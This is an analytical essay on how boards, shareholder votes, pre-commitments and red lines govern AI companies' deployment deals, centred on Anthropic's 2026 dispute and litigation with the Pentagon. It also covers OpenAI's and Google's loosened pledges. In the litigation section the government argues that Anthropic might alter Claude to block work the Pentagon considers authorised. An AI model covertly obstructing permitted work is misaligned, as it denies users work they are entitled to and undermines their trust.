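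The vote also protected only the shareholders who had it. Becht and colleagues found no sign that it changed which takeovers happened near the cut-off, so the buyers' shareholders gained largely at the sellers' expense. Shareholders voting on a deployment deal would likewise have good reason to protect their own money, but less reason to consider the travellers whom a customs agency might wrongly question.

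### Why the UK dropped the vote

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) abolished the compulsory shareholder vote from 29 July 2024. The number of companies listed in the UK had fallen by about 40 percent since 2008 (FCA, 2024), and the regulator wanted to attract more. Shareholders still vote on reverse takeovers, in which the target is at least as large as the buyer or the deal fundamentally changes the buyer's business. For other deals of 25 percent or more, the company now only has to notify the market, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

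The FCA's *Primary Markets Effectiveness Review* (2023) sets out the case against shareholder votes. Companies and their advisers reported that sellers left UK buyers out of competitive auctions because the vote meant delay and uncertainty, even though shareholders nearly always approved. To stay in an auction, a UK buyer might have to offer more than its competitors or promise a large payment if the deal fell through.

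About 31 responses to the consultation, from pension schemes, asset managers and similar investors, opposed the change, while 21 supported it. About ten more, mostly from accountants and advisers, wanted to keep a vote at some threshold. But when the FCA asked investors why they bought shares in countries without such a vote, they acknowledged that they already accepted the risk there. The FCA heard no evidence that the vote made them willing to pay more for British shares.

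In its first consultation on the change, the FCA acknowledged that boards might pursue riskier deals if shareholders could no longer block them. It also asked whether a compulsory delay before completion could replace the vote, but its final rules relied on disclosure.

Becht and colleagues also found that UK buyers subject to a vote abandoned 20 deals after announcing them. Of these, 16 went to a competitor that offered more, and in 14 of those cases the winner did not need a vote. The FCA would count these lost deals as missed opportunities, while Becht and colleagues see them as evidence that the vote stopped managers from overpaying.

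Both could be right about different auctions. In the example above, if a competitor offers 110, the buyer's shareholders are better off losing the auction, because the target is worth only 100 to them. But the seller might prefer 88 from a buyer that can sign today to 90 from one that has to wait for a vote. The waiting buyer's shareholders then miss a gain of 10 that they would have approved. Researchers would need to know how the lost targets performed under their new owners to tell which case was more common.

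A strict escalation rule may not help an AI company negotiate when its competitors have none. A chief executive who can truthfully say that the board won't accept a surveillance clause gains leverage only if the customer has no other supplier, and in February 2026 the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

### Staying below the threshold

American shareholders rarely get a direct say on what their company buys or signs. *Does Shareholder Voting Matter?* (Rodrigues, 2018) quotes a summary of the law in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Shareholders there vote on directors, changes to the company's charter or bylaws, mergers, the sale of substantially all its assets, and closing it down. The list does not include contracts to supply a model to a customer.

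On the New York Stock Exchange, a company needs its shareholders' approval to issue new shares equal to 20 percent or more of those it already has. A buyer that plans to pay for a takeover with its own shares may therefore need a vote, but it can avoid one by paying cash. In 2010 the American food company Kraft was bidding for the British chocolate maker Cadbury. Warren Buffett, whose company was Kraft's largest shareholder, said the price was too high. According to Becht and colleagues, Kraft then changed how it would pay for Cadbury and no longer needed a vote.

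Li, Liu and Wu (2018) looked for this behaviour across many US takeovers in *Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions*. Buyers that wanted to avoid a vote paid more of the price in cash, which they raised by issuing shares and cutting payouts to shareholders. They were more likely to do this when the deal was risky, when their managers' interests differed more from their shareholders', and when large institutions such as pension funds held less of their stock, so the executives who most needed a check were the most likely to escape it. Buyers that avoided a vote also made higher offers, and their share prices did worse when they announced the deal.

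Li and colleagues also compared deals on either side of the 20 percent threshold and found that a vote improved returns, mainly at companies where institutions owned more of the shares. So a vote seems to help most when the voters are able and motivated to study the deal, as a board would also need to be.

Public officials also keep contract values just below the limits where stricter rules begin. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for contracts below certain values. Contracts soon clustered just under those limits, and these went unusually often to firms with anonymous owners. Rodrigo Carril found similar clustering in US federal purchasing in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021), but he concluded that the stricter rules above the limit cost more in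 compliance than they saved in waste, so the government should raise the limit. Clustering under a threshold shows that people want to avoid a rule, but their reason may be that the rule is a nuisance.

Takeovers did not cluster below the UK's 25 percent line. To avoid a shareholder vote, buyers had to stay under that line on all four tests, two of which relied on accounts they had already published. An adviser calculated the ratios and sent them to the regulator, which could overrule the result. Companies also had to add related deals together, so they couldn't avoid the vote by splitting up a large purchase.

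An AI company can copy those features, but a threshold based on its own size would miss most deployment deals. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of groups that had campaigned over the restructuring. That valued the whole company at about $500 billion, so a 25 percent threshold would have been about $125 billion. OpenAI's promise that month to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft was twice that, but its $200 million Pentagon award was 0.04 percent of the company's value. The UK rules also exempted deals in the ordinary course of business, which for an AI company would include selling access to its models.

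A threshold based on the customer or the intended use would cover the Pentagon award. But if the rule applied only to new contracts, a company could avoid that threshold too by amending an existing contract. OpenAI's classified agreement with the Pentagon was an update to an older one. Military staff can also use a model through a contractor such as Palantir, which makes the contractor the AI company's customer on paper. A useful rule would therefore have to cover amendments and resellers.

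### Two hours to sell a company

A board can approve a decision it has barely examined. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving a merger too quickly. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days, by Sunday evening. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday without telling most of the directors its purpose, and explained the deal in a 20-minute talk.

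The directors approved the merger agreement after about two hours, without reading it and without a written valuation of the company. Van Gorkom, who had not read it either, signed it that evening at a social event for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

The judges ruled three to two that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves properly, even though the price was far above the stock's market price and Trans Union's shareholders later approved the sale. The case settled for $23.5 million, much of which Pritzker paid.

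Almost at once, boards began holding longer meetings, often more than one, with lawyers present and detailed minutes. They also began routinely buying fairness opinions, in which an investment bank states that the price is fair from a financial point of view. The personal risk to directors soon fell, however. In 1986 Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies adopted the protection.

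Critics said the ruling had produced paperwork. The law professor Daniel Fischel called it one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law, and predicted that companies would easily find an expert to call a price fair. The bank that writes such an opinion often earns a larger fee if the deal goes through. Darren Kisgen, Jun Qian and Weihong Song found in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (2009) that buyers with an opinion paid somewhat lower premiums, but that investors reacted worse to their deals. The opinions may have lowered prices somewhat, while investors suspected that boards sought them to protect themselves when a deal was weak.

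The critics were probably right that a board can satisfy a court without thinking hard. But directors who must read a contract have a chance to notice what it leaves out. OpenAI's first published terms with the Pentagon did not mention commercial data, and a director with a few hours and legal advice might have asked about the omission.

*Van Gorkom* is only partly comparable to the Pentagon deal. Delaware law requires a board to approve a merger, but a chief executive can normally sign a customer contract without asking the directors. The case concerns how carefully a board decides, so it gives little protection when the decision never reaches the board.

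### The duty to watch central risks

Even when nobody asks them to approve anything, Delaware directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. The rule dates from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which the judge said a claim that directors had breached this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. For more than 20 years afterward, courts dismissed most such claims early.

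In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries for failing to oversee food safety. The company had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Food safety was central to its business because it made little besides ice cream. Yet the shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report problems to the directors. Managers had received several alarming test results before the outbreak, but the minutes showed no sign that they had told the board. The directors could not rely on managers' day-to-day compliance with food regulations, because the duty concerned the board's own oversight.

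Two years later a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million.

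Both rulings let a case continue on the facts the shareholders alleged, without deciding whether the directors had broken their duty. A shareholder still has to show bad faith, meaning the directors either made no real effort to monitor the risk or knew of the danger and did nothing. A board that discusses reports every quarter will usually be safe from liability, even if the reports are poor.

Dangerous behaviour by its models is about as central a risk for an AI company as listeria was for Blue Bell. Its directors therefore have a legal reason to set up a safety committee and insist on regular reports, which could cover important contracts. But their duty of oversight doesn't require them to approve any particular contract, and it is strongest where the company may be breaking the law or endangering its own customers. If a customs agency lawfully used a model to choose which travellers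 to question, and many of them were innocent, the supplier's shareholders would struggle to win a case over it.

These lawsuits also come after the damage, and the money goes to the company rather than to the people harmed. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter boards, though. Investors told the FCA that it discourages American boards from making bad deals, and gave this as one reason they accepted not having a vote there.

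### What the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can stop

Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so either company's directors could order the chief executive not to sign a contract. The powers of the other bodies above the chief executive are less direct.

| Body | Can it stop a contract? | Must it hear beforehand? | Has it ever stopped one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's company board | Yes | No public rule | None known |
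| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Perhaps, if the contract raises safety or security issues | No public rule | None known, though it has delayed models |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Mostly by replacing company directors | No public rule | None known |
| Anthropic's board | Yes | No public rule | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the directors it elects | No public rule | None known |
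| Anthropic's founders, as shareholders | Not directly | No public rule | None known |

"None known" is weak evidence, because a board that quietly rejected a contract would have little reason to announce it.

### OpenAI's board and safety committee

OpenAI's board has been left out of an important decision before. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she was a party to a bitter dispute, but she was in a position to know what the board had been told.

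Almost any threshold for board approval might have missed ChatGPT. OpenAI released it as a free research preview, and it ran on a model from a series the company already sold. Few people expected it to become one of the most widely used products in the world. An escalation rule depends on what people believe at the time, so it can miss a decision whose importance nobody foresees. A company can partly make up for this by telling the board about every launch, even those that don't need its approval.

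A similar question came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert called by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct. The question was hypothetical, so the testimony is not evidence that the events took place.

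OpenAI has since given its directors more formal powers over safety. In September 2024 it announced that Altman would leave the Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Until then, Altman had sat on the committee even though his decisions were the ones it was most likely to question.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The plan needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit kept control under the final plan, and its board appoints the company's directors.

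The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI describes the committee's powers. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. It can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, and must ignore what shareholders stand to gain.

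On paper, this approval right comes closer to sign-off than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive. Whether it covers a deployment deal depends on what counts as safety and security. Supplying a model for military use arguably counts, especially if OpenAI has to train a version that refuses fewer requests, since the committee could treat it as a release. OpenAI could argue that the model had already passed the committee's review and that a customer's lawful use was a commercial matter. The wording of the approval right might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

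The memorandum also lists six things the company can't do without the nonprofit's written approval, including changing its mission and selling material assets. Signing customer contracts is not on the list. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either head office out of California. It doesn't have to give notice when the company signs a contract with an army.

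Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, so he would hear about any contract that reached them. If the chief executive signed one without consulting the board, Kolter would have no special right to know beforehand. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI whether the committee had reviewed the February agreement with the Pentagon.

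The committee uses its power over models. Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a policy document, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed or for how long.

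The committee may have trouble doing more. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. In September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only the nonprofit by late October, but had not yet named one. Two directors who joined in July run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The coalition is critical of OpenAI, but the company could easily correct any errors in these facts.

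The overlap between the boards matters because the nonprofit's strongest power is to replace the company's directors, and nine of the ten people who would have to use that power are company directors themselves. The committee's separate chair partly avoids this problem, which is why his access to information is so important.

### Anthropic's board, trust and founders

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain than an ordinary shareholder when the company wins a large contract. The seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide.

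Neither the founders' voting power nor Anthropic's trust gives anyone outside the board a vote on contracts. The founders can win almost any shareholder vote, but Delaware shareholders don't vote on sales to customers. The trust can choose directors who care about how customers use Claude, and those directors could require the chief executive to bring them every contract with an army or a police force. No public document shows that they have. The trust sees Anthropic's risk reports, but normally only after they have been approved, and the reports don't have to cover individual contracts.

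Anthropic's governance structure does more to protect a decision to refuse a deal. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it risked losing its business with every military contractor. At a listed company with ordinary shares, investors angry about such a refusal could replace the directors with people who would accept the customer's terms. Anthropic's public shareholders can't do this, because the trust elects most of the board and the founders outvote everyone else.

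The same protection would help executives who wanted to sign a bad deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the founders who control the shareholder vote, and he is also the person most likely to negotiate a large contract. Public shareholders who thought a deployment deal was reckless could sell their shares or sue, but they could not remove him. That would be up to the board, where the trust's directors hold the majority, and those directors would have to learn about the contract in time.

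How long these powers will last is uncertain. The founders lose their controlling vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date, but Fortune reported that it can be amended. The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management over a contract, so outsiders can't tell how its directors would behave if a customer gave the company only a few days to sign.

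## Limits adopted in advance

A board that first hears of a contract two days before the deadline has to work out its position while the customer waits. A company can avoid some of that by deciding beforehand what it will refuse. A limit adopted before the deal or pressure it is meant to govern is called a pre-commitment, and the strictest kind is a red line.

Suppose that in January, with no offer to consider, the company that sells to the customs agency publishes a rule that it will not supply a model to pick out travellers unless the customer reports how often the model is wrong. In June the agency offers a large contract without the reports and wants a signature by Friday. The chief executive no longer has to judge within days how much the missing reports matter. If she signs, she breaks a promise that employees, customers and journalists can read. She can truthfully tell the agency that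 breaking it would do her a lot of harm, and the agency may then agree to the reports.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed that last effect in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Negotiators can gain by making it hard for themselves to back down, because the other side must then concede or lose the deal. But if both sides publicly commit to incompatible positions, the talks can fail even though each would have preferred a compromise.

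A limit also has to be clear enough for people to notice when the company breaks it. Suppose signing is worth 60 to the company, and that it loses 100 in trust if people see it break a promise. If the limit is clear, signing is worth 60 − 100 = −40, and the company refuses. If the limit is so vague that people would recognise a breach only one time in four, the expected loss of trust falls to 25, so signing is worth 35 and the company signs. Even a clear limit can fail if the customer threatens to do 50 of damage to a company that refuses, because the company would then lose 40 by signing and 50 by refusing.

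### Experiments on failing projects

Nobody has run an experiment on red lines in AI contracts. The closest research is on escalation of commitment, people's tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists have tested whether setting a target in advance helps people stop.

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked business students to act as executives of a beer company. Each student chose either a light beer or an alcohol-free one to receive extra marketing money. The students then learned that their choice had done badly and divided a new budget between the two beers. Simonson and Staw measured escalation by how much the students gave to the failing beer.

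Some students had set minimum results beforehand and would change course if the beer missed them. Others expected to be judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. For a third group, the researchers made a bad result less threatening. All three groups gave less to the failing beer than students without such help.

William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin studied managers deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product, in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997). The managers showed a strong tendency to keep it on the market, and better information did little to change that. Committing the managers to a predetermined stopping rule before the launch helped, as did bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop or continue.

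The students set their own targets, while the managers were given a rule. Both groups could still keep spending, so the limits influenced their decisions without forcing them. At a company, the person making the decision can often also rewrite the rule months before it would apply, which these short experiments did not test.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of research on what causes escalation. People escalated more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already invested more. This helps explain why a new decision-maker was useful in Boulding and colleagues' study. It also suggests that a chief executive who has spent three months negotiating a contract is poorly placed to judge whether to abandon it.

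The comparison with deployment deals is loose. A manager can tell from sales figures when a product has missed its target, but a company can rarely measure how close a contract comes to allowing mass surveillance. Participants in an experiment also don't face a customer that threatens to ruin them if they stop.

### Two red lines and the Pentagon's demand

Anthropic faced such a threat in February 2026 and kept its limits, which it had adopted well before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Its terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military had used Claude under these restrictions for two years and consistently praised it.

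Anthropic defended its red line on surveillance mainly by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". It also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For its red line on weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That limit could end once the models improved, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable.

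Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, Amodei's emails with Michael, which a court released on 30 June 2026, show that Amodei held consistently to the remaining two. On 15 January Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail, writing that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" how the military runs its operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. The reprint by Internal Tech Emails shows that on 15 February he was still sending Michael "a few points of clarification", with Anthropic's head of policy copied in.

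While these emails stayed polite, Hegseth and Amodei were taking public positions that neither could abandon without people noticing. In his January order on "any lawful use", Hegseth called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". In a long essay published that month, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times.

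### From the ultimatum to the designation

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He then set Friday's deadline and threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act against it. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

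Amodei answered publicly on Thursday. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he wrote that it "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted.

The Decoder, citing The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic learned on Friday morning that Hegseth's team would make an important concession by removing phrases such as "as appropriate", which had left the Pentagon room to reinterpret its promises. The remaining dispute was over commercial data on Americans. In return for the promise it wanted on such data, Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but the Pentagon refused.

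President Trump had told Hegseth that morning that a post attacking Anthropic was ready, and Trump published it while the talks were still going on. Just before the deadline, Michael asked to speak to Amodei. Anthropic's executives said Amodei was meeting his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation minutes later.

The talks continued even then. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei soon wrote publicly of productive conversations, and Michael replied on X that there was "no active" negotiation. The two statements may refer to different days, but Michael's "very close" email of 4 March shows that the Pentagon was more flexible in private than in public. Schelling described this kind of failure. Hegseth had declared that the Pentagon's position "will never waver", so any compromise would have looked like a retreat.

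### Why Anthropic held

We can't tell from one case whether Anthropic's published limits led it to refuse the Pentagon. Anthropic kept the two limits it had defended in public and gave up most of the others in private, which suggests that the published limits had an effect. But it may have defended those two in public because it cared about them most, in which case it would have refused even without a published limit.

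Anthropic also lacked the structure that worked in the experiments, because Amodei negotiated the contract himself and, as far as outsiders know, also led the decision to refuse it. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions at that point, so the limits were less absolute at the start than after Amodei defended them in public.

Anthropic stood to lose whether it kept the limits or dropped them. It told the court that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values" and undermine its founding purpose. Employees who had joined for that purpose might have left. But if the full ban stood, Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from military contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion.

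The government later weakened the case for accepting the terms by arguing in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. The judge took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting. But the government's claim was a lawyer's argument, made months after Hegseth had presented acceptance in February as the way to avoid punishment.

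### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a model are acceptable. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

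There is also a practical argument against letting each supplier write its own limits. Soldiers would have to know which rules applied to which model, and people could disagree during an operation about what a word such as "surveillance" covered. The military would also depend on a private company's interpretation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that its contract allowed. The remark came from an unnamed executive talking to a software vendor, and Amodei confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

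The argument is weaker against limits a company states before signing, because the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at a hearing in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

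Lawful use can also be a poor standard when technology changes faster than the law. For example, AI makes commercial data far more revealing. The Pentagon can reply that Congress should then change the law, and that one company's limit is a poor substitute because the next supplier might not share it. OpenAI's agreement that same evening supports this reply.

### The litigation so far

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had made separate designations under two laws. One case, in California, challenged the designation under a 2010 law on military procurement. The other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and challenged the designation under a 2018 law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

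On 26 March the Californian judge suspended the government's measures while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The appeals court in Washington refused a similar request on 8 April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

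The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August the Californian judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking in public, had given it no proper chance to respond and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. The judge noted that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

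On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

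On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

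The outcome will affect what other companies risk by keeping to their red lines. If Anthropic wins, a supplier that refuses a government's terms risks losing the contract. If Anthropic loses, the supplier may also risk being labelled a security threat. In the earlier example, a supplier loses nothing by refusing in the first case and loses 50 in the second.

### Google's weapons and surveillance pledges

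Google adopted its best-known limits after a protest. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter in 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles in *AI at Google*. They listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Pichai wrote that Google would continue other work with governments and the military, such as cybersecurity and training, and that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

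The principles seem to have had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would be consistent with the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2021 it signed the Nimbus contract with Israel despite its pledge on surveillance. Because the pledge referred to "internationally accepted norms", the company could argue that the contract did not violate it.

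On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of AI uses it had said it would refuse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the new approach in *Responsible AI*. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should therefore work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

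Google made the pledges under staff pressure, which had weakened by the time it removed them. In April 2024 it had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over Nimbus. The pledges did not require a vote, a delay or an outside opinion before managers could drop them. Five months after removing them, Google received its Pentagon award. No public evidence shows that it changed the principles to win that award, but because the pledges were already gone, it never had to explain how the award fitted with them.

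The history of Maven supports one of Google's arguments. Google's withdrawal kept its own staff out of the work, but the programme continued and the military obtained the technology from other companies. Palantir became a major supplier, and its Maven system later ran on Claude.

### OpenAI's military ban and its clause on rivals

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. OpenAI then dropped the military ban but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The Intercept noticed the change, and OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency improve cybersecurity, fitted its mission.

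OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable, since a ban on anything military would also rule out translating a hospital form for an army doctor. But the company replaced a limit that anyone could apply with one that takes interpretation. For example, a model that sorts intelligence reports for an air force doesn't develop a weapon, but it may help someone choose a target. OpenAI made the change about 17 months before its first large Pentagon award, so, as at Google, the original limit was never tested by a contract.

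OpenAI's second change was to its framework for catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI had promised in the earlier version not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The April 2025 version allows it to release more dangerous models if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can also reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards.

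To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor's release has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions prevent it from quietly weakening its safeguards because of a rumour. But OpenAI makes the judgements itself, and if the competitor is careless, having stronger safeguards is a low standard.

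Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn also quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the openness but warned against dropping a risk from the rules just as models came close to posing it.

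One argument for the clause is that a company's safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available, and companies might break a rule that didn't account for this. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. The framework still slowed OpenAI's work on Astra in August 2026, so a company can make a policy more flexible and still obey the parts that remain.

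### Anthropic's dependence on competitors

Anthropic also loosened an important commitment on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. No public evidence connects the two events, and a complete rewrite must have taken much longer than the final week of the dispute. The red lines were in a different document and did not change.

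Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. If it could not, it would have to stop. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by cooperating. If one careful company pauses and its competitors don't, dangerous models still arrive, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

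The company replaced its promise with commitments that depend partly on what competitors do. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
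- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these cases. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay then, though that is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In April, the company clarified that it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but that is much weaker than promising to pause.

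Tegmark and Marcus's criticism of OpenAI's clause also applies here. If every company waits for the others, none will act, and each can cite a competitor as its reason. A firm promise puts pressure on competitors that a conditional one does not, because customers and governments can ask them why they have not matched it. A conditional promise also lets the company that wants to continue judge how careful its competitors are.

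Anthropic's best argument for conditional promises is that they can help companies cooperate. Two competitors may both slow down if each promises to do so when the other does, even if neither would risk it alone. This works only if each can check what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement, and it favours having outside bodies assess every developer's safety case. Until such bodies exist, conditional promises are hard to enforce.

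The same reasoning applies to deployment deals. A pledge to refuse a clause if competitors also refused it would not have protected Anthropic in February, because OpenAI was already negotiating. An unconditional limit protected Anthropic's position but did not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

### What made it costly to break a limit

| Limit | Who could change it | What made breaking or dropping it costly | What happened |
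|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two red lines | Anthropic's leaders | Repeated public statements, the company's founding purpose, possible loss of staff | Held in February 2026 |
| Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance | Google's management | Mass protest in 2018, much weaker by 2025 | Removed in February 2025 |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | OpenAI's management | Press criticism | Removed in January 2024 |
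| OpenAI's required safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, after advice | A duty to announce any reduction | Exception for rivals' releases added in April 2025 |
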